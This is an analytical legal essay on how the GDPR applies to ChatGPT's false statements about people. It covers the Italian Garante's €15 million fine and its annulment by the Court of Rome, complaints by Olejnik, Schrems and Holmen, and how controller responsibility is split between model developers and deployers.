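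- offer a tool for obtaining the correction of personal data that ChatGPT processed inaccurately when generating content or, if correction was technically impossible, their erasure.

The remaining conditions dealt mainly with users' data, age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media.

When the Garante set the condition on correction, it assumed that an answer about a person is personal data and that OpenAI is responsible for it, whoever typed the question. The condition is weak authority for either point because the Garante set it within two weeks of the emergency order, after OpenAI had offered a letter of commitments, and no court has examined it.

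On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions. On correction, it said only that it was continuing its research and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through its objection and erasure form. By November it was saying that it would correct errors where possible, for example by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and would otherwise keep the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

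Blocking an answer stops people from reading a false claim, but it doesn't correct the claim or erase it from the model's weights. OpenAI said it handled erasure requests with one filter on ChatGPT's answers and another on the training data for future models. The Garante never decided whether this was enough. It later fined OpenAI for breaching only one of the nine conditions, which concerned the information campaign.

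The emergency order still led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age checks within weeks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI confirmed that people who did not use ChatGPT initially had no way to opt out, and that it introduced one after the Garante intervened.

### Duties to people who never used ChatGPT

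The Garante distinguished two kinds of processing. OpenAI handled its users' data, and it trained its models on web pages that described many people who were not users. OpenAI was the controller of both kinds of processing, so it had to inform both groups.

The decision does not explain why OpenAI was the controller, and it does not record that the company denied this. The facts left little doubt about OpenAI's role. More than 99% of the initial training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. OpenAI told the Garante that neither Common Crawl nor its other suppliers helped prepare the data for training. The only processor with a prominent role was Yoti, which OpenAI had hired to check the ages of Italian users.

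OpenAI instead disputed when the GDPR began to apply. It said that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and became subject to the regulation only once people in the EU discovered and began using it. The Garante replied that the test in Article 3(2) is whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, not whether they find it, and that a free, easy-to-use website open to the whole world showed that intention from the first day.

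This reasoning is stronger for ChatGPT users than for other people. Article 3(2)(a) covers a foreign company's processing if it relates to offering services to "such data subjects" in the EU, which could mean that the people offered the service must be the same people whose data the company processes. The Garante did not discuss that reading, though it could have answered that OpenAI offered ChatGPT to everyone in Italy, including those who didn't use it. The point has mattered less since OpenAI opened an Irish subsidiary, because Article 3(1) covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities.

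On the duty to inform, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 research papers, posts and notices it had published since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people would have looked for them, and found that the privacy policy in force in March 2023 gave no information to people who did not use ChatGPT. It said these people had practically no expectation that OpenAI would use their data. These non-users potentially included anyone in Italy with public information about them on the web, compared with 1.8 million monthly users.

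The legal basis for this finding is open to criticism because the Garante relied on Article 13, which applies when a controller collects data from the person concerned. Article 14 is the natural provision for data taken from websites, and it includes an exception for disproportionate effort. OpenAI invoked Article 14's exceptions in its appeal, but the court did not rule on that argument.

OpenAI also said that it had received no complaints or requests from people exercising their rights between November 2022 and March 2023, and that users had therefore presumably suffered no harm. This is weak evidence that non-users were unharmed because, like Ana Berg, they might never see the answers about them.

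### What became of the accuracy complaint

In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle because ChatGPT generated false information about people. OpenAI replied that it warned users about errors, that no language model could be completely accurate, and that a November 2023 study had found its models invented facts less often than its main competitors' models. It said it was improving accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because anyone should rely on it as a source of facts.

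The Garante responded by citing the preliminary findings of a task force the EDPB had set up to coordinate the national investigations. The task force accepted that OpenAI's purpose was to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but found that users were likely to take its answers as fact, including answers about people. A warning therefore helps a company meet its duty of transparency but does not release it from the accuracy principle. This weakens the argument that a model's only purpose is to produce plausible text.

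The Garante then stopped short of a decision. It considered the legal question far from resolved and noted that OpenAI was still developing its safeguards. It therefore classed the alleged breach as continuing and sent the file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The €15 million fine was for other matters:

| Issue | The Garante's classification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | Finished on 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
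| No documented legal basis for training before launch | Finished on 30 November 2022 | Part of a €9 million fine |
| Poor information for users and others | Finished on 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| No age checks | Finished on 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| Inadequate information campaign | Finished on 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |
| Whether legitimate interests justify training | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |
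| False information about people | Continuing | Sent to Ireland |

The Garante also ordered a new information campaign, lasting six months, on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

### How a company comes to have one regulator

Under Article 55 of the GDPR, each national authority is responsible for its own territory, so a company that serves Europe from outside the EU can face a separate investigation in every member state. Companies with an establishment in the EU avoid this through the one-stop-shop. Article 56 makes the authority in the country of a company's main or only establishment the lead authority for its cross-border processing. The lead authority deals with the company and adopts the decision, but Article 60 requires it to cooperate with the other authorities concerned.

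A company cannot gain this advantage through paperwork alone, because the EDPB expects an establishment to be a real operation with a lasting purpose. But the company can still choose the country where it sets up that operation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, OpenAI followed Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok to Ireland.

Which company is the controller therefore also affects which regulator handles the case. If the recruitment agency is the controller of the statement about Ana Berg, the authority in the agency's country would normally handle it. If OpenAI had supplied the model and were the controller, the DPC would lead. Ana Berg could complain to her own national authority either way, but if OpenAI were the controller, that authority would have to work through the DPC. The UK is outside the one-stop-shop, so its regulator can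 act on its own.

OpenAI set up its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The DPC formally recognised it as an establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had sent its formal accusations, but it did not adopt its decision until November 2024. OpenAI said that from February 2024 the subsidiary was the contracting party for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and acted as controller or processor. Under the CJEU's factual test, the US parent would remain responsible despite that statement if its staff still decided why and how to process the data.

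### Why the Court of Rome annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the fine, and in March 2025 the court suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, a single judge annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* reported on the court's reasons when they became public in May.

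Both sides relied on the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which covers companies that open their first EU establishment during an investigation. Under the opinion, pending cases pass to the authority in the country of establishment unless the first authority has already adopted a final decision. The first authority's earlier steps remain valid, and the new authority can use the first one's evidence.

The Garante maintained that this applied only to continuing infringements, which it defined as a single act or omission that lasts for some time, or a series of similar unlawful acts. In its view, an infringement that ended before 15 February 2024 stayed with the authority that was competent when it happened, so the Garante could fine OpenAI for the launch and leave the rest to Ireland. It cited paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB described the opinion's subject as "mainly" continuing infringements.

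The judge disagreed, reasoning that "mainly" does not mean "only". The EDPB had explained that it used the word because a company's establishment can change during an infringement only if the infringement lasts for some time. Continuing infringements are therefore the most common case, but the opinion does not exclude finished ones. OpenAI's case was still pending when the DPC recognised the subsidiary, so on this reading the Garante should have handed over all of it.

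The court also had practical reasons for preferring a single regulator. The date of a final decision is easy to establish, but lawyers can disagree about whether an infringement has ended. If competence depended on whether it had ended, a court would have to examine the infringement before it knew whether the right authority had brought the case. Several authorities might also each handle part of the same case, as happened here when the Garante kept some charges and sent others to Ireland.

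The Garante's decision supports the worry about uncertainty. It classed the failure to check ages as completed on the day ChatGPT launched but, when assessing its seriousness, treated it as lasting until 30 March 2023. A four-month failure seems to fit the Garante's definition of a continuing one, although this one ended long before OpenAI had an Irish establishment.

The Garante had also argued that the rules in force at the time of an infringement determine which authority may punish it. The judge considered this irrelevant because the facts had changed but the rules had not. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. The GDPR lets a national authority act in purely local cases, take urgent provisional measures, or handle a case the lead authority declines, but the court found that none of these exceptions applied.

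The judge acknowledged that the opinion is not binding law, but treated it as authoritative guidance because the GDPR does not expressly regulate a change of establishment during an investigation. That makes the result easier to challenge than if it rested on the regulation's text.

The judge upheld the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, on competence, without examining the other nine. She therefore did not rule on the merits, including whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it had informed people properly, whether the GDPR applied from the day of the launch, and what a controller owes to people who never used its chatbot. The Garante's reasoning on these questions has no legal force now, but no court has rejected it.

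### Whether anyone can still punish the launch

Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the judgment may leave no regulator competent to act on what OpenAI did before its subsidiary existed. They reason that a lead authority gets its power from a company's establishment, and OpenAI had no establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The court explained why the Garante had lost its competence but not how Ireland could have gained it.

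Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because its operator has no EU establishment. If the operator opened one and had it recognized a month before the first fine, the court's reasoning would make that fine unlawful, along with any later fines from the other authorities. If the new lead authority could not punish earlier conduct either, a company could break the law at launch and avoid a fine by opening an EU office before any regulator finished investigating.

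*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a note by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, takes the opposite view. It expects the DPC to deal with the alleged infringements, so that the file "merely changes hands". The EDPB's opinion supports this, since it expressly provides for the transfer of cases that began before the company had any EU establishment, and a transfer would make little sense if the DPC had no power to decide the case.

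But the opinion would still make sense if it covered only infringements that continue after the company arrives. The GDPR's definitions also support Christakis and Monga. Article 56 gives the lead authority power over "cross-border processing", which Article 4(23) defines as processing in the context of the activities of one or more establishments in the EU. OpenAI had no such establishment in November 2022, so its processing arguably did not meet that definition, even though it affected people across Europe. The judge quoted the definition without addressing this problem.

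Christakis and Monga are less convincing when they say that the court erased the distinction between finished and continuing infringements without examining it. The judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction, and her concern about legal certainty is serious. But she did not explain who should act if the lead authority's power does not reach back that far. Christakis and Monga think this may be a question for the CJEU, whose answer would bind both countries.

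For false statements about people, the gap matters less than argued, because the Garante itself classed the accuracy complaint as continuing, so Ireland is competent on either reading, at least for the period since February 2024. In urgent cases, national authorities can also adopt provisional measures under Article 66 for up to three months, even against a company with a lead authority elsewhere.

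### The file in Dublin

There is no public sign that the Garante has challenged the judgment. In March 2026, before it had seen the reasons, it said it could not yet decide whether to do so. The press summary of the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), published that July, mentions neither the annulment nor an appeal, although a report on the previous year would not necessarily cover them.

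Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and individuals complained about what it generated about them. But according to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Garante's decision was still the only final one in Europe about the launch when the Court of Rome ruled. Some of the other cases may have stalled because Ireland had become the lead authority.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has announced no inquiry into OpenAI. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries announced that year, including one into the social network X's use of personal data to train AI models. In February 2026 the DPC opened another inquiry into X, over sexualised images of real people that users could reportedly obtain from its chatbot Grok. The DPC is therefore willing to open formal cases about generative AI, including about what a model produces.

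Much of the Data Protection Commission's work is less formal. In 2024, for example, it persuaded Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts by almost a year. On 4 December 2026, it disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that it had recently held talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and model training. Such talks can change a product faster than a fine can, but they produce no ruling that someone in Ana Berg's position could rely on.

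Accuracy does not seem to be a priority in the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) supervision of AI. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), its report on that work from 2021 to 2025, has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. Two years after the Garante referred the complaint, the DPC has published no decision on whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the GDPR.

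## People who complained about what ChatGPT said of them

While the Garante investigated ChatGPT as a whole, several people complained about particular statements ChatGPT had generated about them. Łukasz Olejnik did so in Poland in 2023, Max Schrems in Austria in 2024 and Arve Hjalmar Holmen in Norway in 2025. As in the Italian case, OpenAI offered ChatGPT directly to the public, so the only other possible controller was the user who typed the question. No regulator has published a decision on any of these complaints.

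### Olejnik's publications

Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his own biography. It gave the wrong title and date for one of his articles and credited him with several others he had not written. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI to correct the article's details and to tell him what data it had about him. *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, by his lawyer, Gawronski (2023), quotes OpenAI's replies.

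OpenAI said that ChatGPT predicts the most likely next word, which is not always the most accurate one, and that it warned users about this in the interface and its terms. It said it could not change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name. In response to his access request, it offered data such as his account details and chat history, but no copy of any training data about him.

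Gawronski argued that blocking the name did not correct or erase the data. In his view, OpenAI had only restricted its use of the data, a step Olejnik had not requested. He accepted that the accuracy principle is not absolute, but thought a controller must act when someone reports an error. He also argued that OpenAI should have listed people who ask ChatGPT about Olejnik as a category of recipients of his data, which implies that OpenAI discloses the data to them.

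In his complaint, Olejnik asked the Polish regulator, UODO, to order OpenAI to give him access to his personal data and correct it. He also asked UODO to make OpenAI hand over its data protection impact assessment, a document in which a controller analyses the risks of its processing. According to UODO, he also objected that OpenAI had not informed him when it acquired his data in 2021.

### A date of birth

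In April 2024, the Vienna campaign group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that noyb's founder, Schrems, confirmed that he was the complainant.

Schrems had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date. OpenAI replied that it could do so only by blocking all information about him, and that this would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to information about a public figure. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), which announced the complaint, also quotes OpenAI's view that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". The complaint relied on the accuracy principle and also on the right of access, because OpenAI had not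 told Schrems which data it processed about him or where the false date came from.

OpenAI's argument about freedom of information applies to the true statements about Schrems but not to the false date. Under *TU and RE*, the right to inform does not cover false information, but a search engine need not delist an article over a minor error. A wrong birthday in an otherwise accurate biography could well be minor, so OpenAI might have had a good defence if Schrems had asked it to delete the whole biography. But he wanted it to correct one date, and the right to correction in Article 16 has no exception for small errors.

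### The invented murders

Holmen, a private individual from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer gave the correct home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to that between his own sons. noyb (2025) reproduces the answer in the complaint it filed for him in Norway, where the GDPR applies through the European Economic Area.

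Those details would make the story more believable to anyone who knew the family. They may also matter legally, because if the model learned them from its training data, OpenAI can hardly say that it processed nothing about Holmen. But noyb did not establish how ChatGPT arrived at the details, and the model may have guessed them as part of the invented story.

The complaint names OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco, as the controller. noyb argued that the people who decide why and how the language model processes data are based in the United States. It described the Dublin subsidiary as probably a "pro forma office", pointing to its shared premises and to a LinkedIn search that found 22 employees, mostly in sales and customer support. noyb added that even if the subsidiary made some decisions, it would be at most a joint controller, and Article 26(3) would let Holmen exercise his rights against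 either company.

This evidence is thin but relevant, because the controller is whoever makes the decisions in practice. Gawronski had made a similar argument in Poland, citing a 2019 decision in which the French regulator fined Google directly because its Irish company lacked decision-making power. Both complainants also had a tactical reason to name the American company, since naming the Irish one would have sent their cases to Ireland under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. The complaint itself is weaker on which American company is responsible. It first identifies OpenAI Global, LLC as the model's operator and later concludes that OpenAI OpCo does the processing, without explaining how they are related.

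noyb alleged a breach of only one provision, the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). It asked Norway's regulator to:

- order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen;
- restrict the processing of his data during the investigation and notify everyone who had received the output;
- impose a fine, which it put forward as a suggestion.

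The complaint relies on Article 5, which makes this a case about what OpenAI should have done before anyone complained. It does not invoke Article 10, the rule on criminal convictions, even though the false claim was about a conviction. It also does not invoke the rights to correction and erasure, although Holmen had contacted OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. The argument is incomplete because noyb does not identify a step that OpenAI could have taken and did not. It infers that OpenAI failed to take every reasonable step from the fact that ChatGPT's claim was false.

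After Holmen last asked his question, OpenAI released a model that can search the web, and noyb accepted that this might make ChatGPT less likely to repeat the story. It objected that the original conversation still existed, and has also argued that the false data may remain in the model. That depends on how the claim arose. If the model made up the murders because it had little information about Holmen, its weights may contain no false statement about him, only a tendency to make up details when information is missing. Web search supplies some of that information but doesn't remove the tendency, so the model could still make up claims when a search finds nothing, or when another company's product uses it without search.

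### Waiting for Dublin

Both noyb complaints have reached Ireland's DPC, even though they named the American company. According to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it was not solely competent, and the complaint moved to a complaint-handling unit at the DPC in January 2025. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, showed the Austrian complaint still pending two years and five months after filing. Meyerdierks and Jansen reported in October 2026 that the DPC was also handling Holmen's complaint.

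In May 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (Newman, 2025) reported that the president of Poland's regulator expected to announce a decision within weeks, but none has become public. Olejnik's case may also end up in Dublin. If OpenAI's refusal to correct his biography is an infringement at all, it looks like a continuing one, and even the Garante accepted that continuing infringements pass to the new lead authority.

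The Data Protection Commission (DPC) can also close a complaint without deciding who was right. In October 2023, someone complained to the Dutch regulator about OpenAI's response to their request for a copy of all their personal data used in training. According to the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI eventually provided the personal data it held and explained that its training data had no index of people like a search engine's. OpenAI said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about the person. It found no match for the complainant's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training.

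The complainant told OpenAI in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied, but did not reply when the Data Protection Commission later asked whether they accepted the outcome. Under Irish law, the complaint then counted as resolved and withdrawn. The record lists OpenAI Ireland as the respondent and treats it as the controller without giving reasons, so noyb's argument that the Irish company decides nothing important remains unaddressed. A campaign group that wants a precedent is less likely than an individual to let its case lapse.

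### Whether probable text can be inaccurate

OpenAI's reply to Olejnik suggests a general defence. If ChatGPT only predicts likely words, its answer is not a record, so there may be nothing to correct. The law professor Théodore Christakis, later a co-author of *Establish, Then Escape?*, developed this view in an article for IAPP in late 2024. He argued that language models are not databases, and that applying the accuracy principle to them in the traditional way may be neither feasible nor appropriate.

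He relied partly on a discussion paper that the Hamburg data protection authority published in July 2024. The authority concluded that language models contain no personal data, because training turns text into numbers that no longer refer to particular people. If so, nobody can demand the correction or erasure of data in the model itself. Critics reply that a model can reproduce some facts that appeared often in its training data, such as Donald Trump's date of birth, and that whatever comes out of the model must have been in it.

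Whichever side is right, OpenAI cannot use the argument to excuse the displayed answer. The Hamburg authority distinguishes the model from the whole AI system, such as ChatGPT, and holds that a controller must respect people's rights when the system's output contains personal data. On this view, OpenAI would still have to deal with the story about Holmen, but it could do so by filtering ChatGPT's answers, and noyb would have no right to insist on fine-tuning. A filter in ChatGPT would not stop the same story from appearing in another product built on the model.

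Christakis also drew on provisional guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), under which the accuracy a system needs depends on its purpose. Invention that is acceptable in a tool for brainstorming or fiction would be unacceptable in a medical or legal one. In the IAPP article he warned against fines for every harmless mistake, such as a wrong guess at a celebrity's birth date. That is a fair objection to punishing OpenAI over Schrems's birthday, but a weak one in Holmen's case, because Holmen asked a factual question and got a factual-sounding answer that falsely accused him of murdering his children.

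### Warnings and the EDPB taskforce

The EDPB taskforce that the Garante cited on accuracy considered OpenAI's warnings in a report of 23 May 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes that the report contains only "preliminary views". The report has still influenced later arguments, partly because there is no final decision to cite.

According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, the taskforce wants providers to tell users explicitly that generated text "may be biased or made up". Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that such measures help prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

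The accuracy principle protects the person described, and a warning to the reader may not be enough to do that. A neighbour who read ChatGPT's answer about Holmen might notice the disclaimer and still wonder about him, because the answer correctly named his home town and said he had three sons. The disclaimer could prompt the neighbour to check, so it counts as one reasonable step among several. noyb overstates the case when it treats OpenAI's warnings as an admission that its model cannot comply with the law, because Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps, not perfect answers. The warnings do show that OpenAI knew its service might generate false statements about real people.

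The taskforce also did not accept that correction is too difficult. It noted that OpenAI suggested erasure when it could not correct an error. The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* quotes the taskforce's statement that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". This makes better sense as a rule about decisions before release than as a literal demand, because the accuracy principle requires only reasonable steps, not impossible ones. Article 25 applies from the design stage, so a company that releases a model it cannot correct is responsible for that choice. Gawronski relied on Article 25 in the Polish complaint.

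### The user as controller

OpenAI told Olejnik in an email that Article 22 did not apply because a human user always prompts ChatGPT, so a human is always involved. That argument is weak after the *SCHUFA* ruling, in which the score was an automated decision even though a lender had asked for it. A provider might still make a similar argument about control, that the user decides to ask about a person and so determines the purpose of the answer.

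Under the test from the Like-button and health-app cases, the user has a purpose and some influence. Someone who asks "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" chooses the person and sends the name to OpenAI. They could be a controller for that step, much as Fashion ID was for the transmission of its visitors' data. But asking an open question does not determine whether the answer will contain a murder conviction. That depends on the training methods, default settings and filters, which OpenAI chose. The user would be at most a joint controller, and this would not release OpenAI from its own responsibility.

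Many users have no duties under the GDPR because it exempts personal or household activity. The CJEU interprets this exemption narrowly. It refused to apply the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A private person who asks ChatGPT about a neighbour and tells nobody is probably exempt, but loses the exemption by posting the answer publicly.

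If the household exemption also covered the chatbot's provider, the law would have an odd gap. Holmen typed the question about himself, so if the user were the only controller, he would be responsible for the accusation against him, and the exemption would remove even that responsibility.

| What the user does | The user's likely position | The chatbot company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about a neighbour and keeps the answer private | Exempt | Still responsible for generating the answer |
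| Posts the answer on a public page | Controller of the post | Still responsible for generating the answer |
| Supplies a false accusation and asks for a public post about it | Controller of the accusation and the post | Can show that the falsehood came from the user, but must still handle the data lawfully |
| Asks as part of a job | Normally acts for the employer, which is the controller | Depends on its arrangement with the employer |

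The table applies when the chatbot company acts for its own purposes, as OpenAI does when it offers ChatGPT to the public. When an organisation deploys a chatbot for its own work, the Hamburg authority considers that organisation responsible for the prompts and the outputs. This fits the example of the recruiter who asks about Ana Berg, because the recruiter is asking on the agency's behalf. The authority's view is less persuasive as a complete answer, because the agency can forbid certain questions and check the replies but cannot see why the model invented a conviction.

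Providers' terms of service commonly make users solely responsible for outputs, although users have no control over how the model works. The taskforce rejected a version of this approach for what people type into ChatGPT. According to Global Relay and Silicon Republic, the taskforce considered it unfair for a provider to pass its own risks on to data subjects through a clause in the terms. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public and had to expect that people would enter personal data, so it remains responsible for complying with the GDPR when they do.

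The taskforce was discussing inputs and did not decide that a user can never be a controller, but its reasoning also applies to false answers about other people. If a company cannot use its terms to pass its duties to a user who has accepted them, those terms can hardly reduce its duties to someone like Ana Berg, who has never seen them. A provider can still ban harmful prompts and close the accounts of people who write them. It can also show that a particular falsehood came from a user, which may reduce its share of the responsibility or a fine.

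## A business that builds on another company's model

OpenAI both trained the model behind ChatGPT and offered the chatbot to the public, so the people who complained about its answers did not have to choose between a developer and a deployer. Ana Berg would have to choose, because the recruitment agency designed the assistant and uses it to screen applicants, but another company trained the model. Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, deals only with products where one controller deploys both the model and the system around it, and leaves situations like hers to further research.

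### What the standard terms cover

Developers may sell access to their models on non-negotiable terms that treat the customer as the controller and the developer as the processor, according to Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also observed in its August 2024 consultation paper, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, that many companies had presented themselves as controller and processor where joint control might be more accurate.

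If the agency accepted terms of this kind, the contract would name it as the controller of everything its staff enter, and the developer would promise to process that material only on the agency's instructions. The agency would also promise to check the output before relying on it. The contract would give no rights to people outside it, so the agency would have to deal with any false statement about an applicant.

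"Processor" describes the developer well for Ana Berg's CV and the recruiter's question. The agency collected the CV, decided what to ask, and sent both to the developer solely to get an answer. The label fits much less well for the fraud conviction the model invented. The agency didn't supply the conviction or ask the model to invent one, and it has never seen the model's training data.

An error does not by itself make a processor a controller. A payroll bureau that pays the wrong amount is still a processor, and so is a translation bureau that turns a witness into a defendant. The developer can argue that it is in the same position, because the agency ordered a summary and received a bad one. But the payroll bureau works from its client's figures, by rules the client can check, while the agency cannot check how the model came to report a conviction. The developer had also made the decisions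 that largely determine what the model does when it lacks information, and it made them for all its customers before the agency signed a contract.

### The ICO's analysis of the supply chain

The ICO treats training, fine-tuning and use as separate processing activities and assigns roles for each according to who really influences it. A developer that collects training data and builds a model from them is the controller of that work. When another business then deploys the model, the ICO sees three possibilities:

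- The two companies are joint controllers if both take part in deciding how and why each operation happens.
- The developer is a processor if it acts on the instructions of a customer who can influence both the purposes and the means. In practice, the developer may have to give the customer enough information to verify that the processing is lawful.
- The developer plays no role if it merely made a product that others chose to use, for example one that it did not train on personal data.

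To choose between them, the ICO looks at "overarching decisions" about the nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing. The customer usually decides the context and purpose. A law firm that uses a language model to summarise legal documents, for instance, has chosen the problem to solve and the setting. But the developer normally chooses the sources of the training data, the model's architecture and the settings that govern how it learns. The ICO reasons that these choices can partly determine how the model will process data once a customer uses it.

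Customers have least influence over "closed-access" models, which they can use but cannot inspect or fundamentally modify. The ICO says a customer in that position can either ask the developer for the information it needs to make its own decisions, or recognise that it lacks control over part of the processing and identify the developer as the controller or joint controller of that part. On this analysis, the agency is responsible for deciding to screen Ana Berg with a language model, while the developer's decisions affect whether the model fills a gap in her biography with an invented crime.

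Developers resisted this conclusion. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* reports only 16 responses, five from the technology sector. The developers accepted that they are controllers when they build a model, but not when a customer deploys it. Technology companies and trade bodies mostly argued that developers are only processors during deployment because they have too little influence over it. They conceded that joint control was possible in some scenarios, but thought that customers usually have entirely separate purposes.

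Other objections were practical. One trade body feared that the party with more bargaining power would push its duties onto the other and that joint arrangements would delay replies to people who ask for their data. A technology company thought joint control would only create confusion and preferred contracts with clearly defined roles.

The ICO still considers it unlikely, given current practices, that developers of closed-access models can claim to be only processors at the deployment stage, and a contract cannot override the facts. It also rejected the argument that a developer using a customer's data to improve its own models remains a processor because the customer also benefits.

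The ICO's case rests partly on how little customers know. Almond (2024) announced the outcome in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* and reported a serious lack of transparency in the industry, especially about training data. If customers must be able to verify a processor's compliance, a developer that keeps its training data secret undermines its own claim to be a processor.

The ICO's reasoning is weaker on purposes than on means. It says that developers and deployers often have "shared objectives", but does not identify what objective a model developer shares with, say, a recruitment agency. At one point it says that joint control is more likely where both parties retain shared objectives "or" influence during deployment. The CJEU requires both, so a court would still have to explain why the developer's interest goes beyond payment for a tool.

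The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, argued in its reply to the consultation that joint control should not be the starting assumption. CIPL (2024) compared the developer to a software maker, which may have no role in what its customers do with a product. The comparison is less convincing for a model that can add claims about people from its own training than for a spreadsheet program, which contains only the names its user types in. The law firm Cripps accepted most of the ICO's analysis but expected joint control to be hard to divide in practice. Cripps' *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?* therefore proposed a new legal category of controller for generative AI, which indicates that the existing categories fit poorly.

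### What the ICO has added in 2026

The ICO has not yet turned its position into a statutory code. In a January 2026 report on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), the ICO listed the allocation of controller and processor responsibilities among the new risks. In a plan it prepared for the government that May, the ICO (2026) still described its AI code of practice as under development.

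On 8 October the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had changed their data practices or promised to (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). According to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026), their commitments cover clearer explanations of training and better ways for people to exercise their rights, but the ICO accepts that nobody has settled how to remove a person's details from a trained model.

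The ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents that day. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document whose topics include who counts as the controller. The document is not binding, but the replies will inform the statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. The call could well cover an assistant that reads applications and searches the web by itself.

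Heaton, who advises businesses on technology, tells them that they are responsible for such a tool and that the company that built it mostly is not. Heaton is right that the business is responsible, since the agency cannot blame the software. But the claim about the developer goes further than the ICO's published position, which is that developers of closed-access models often share the responsibility.

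The ICO's most recent statement on the subject, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), was published on 13 November and concerns advertising. It says organisations need evidence about data sources, responsibilities and controls, and should not rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. If the ICO takes the same view of recruitment, the agency could not defend itself just by producing the developer's terms.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

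The developer's legal position also depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data. If they do, a developer that releases the weights is disclosing personal data, and a business that downloads them is storing it. If they do not, the GDPR applies only once someone uses the model in a way that involves personal data.

The Hamburg authority concluded in July 2024 that a model's weights contain no personal data. Researchers have extracted such data from models, but Christakis reports that the authority did not think this showed that models store it. The authority argued that a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort, and that most users lack the skill and time to extract data in this way. In its view, merely storing a model is not processing.

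Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm warned that this view would free developers from responsibility for inaccurate output about public figures. Christakis replies that the authority expressly requires chatbot providers to respect people's rights in the output. That answers the criticism for ChatGPT, where the provider is also the developer. In Ana Berg's case, however, the agency alone might be responsible, and it can filter the assistant's answers but cannot retrain the model.

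The EDPB rejected a general exemption in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, summarise the EDPB's view that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if nobody can extract personal data about people in the training set by reasonable means, and if its output does not relate to those people. Regulators have to assess each model individually. Christakis writes that France's CNIL and the conference of German data protection authorities also seem to favour a case-by-case approach.

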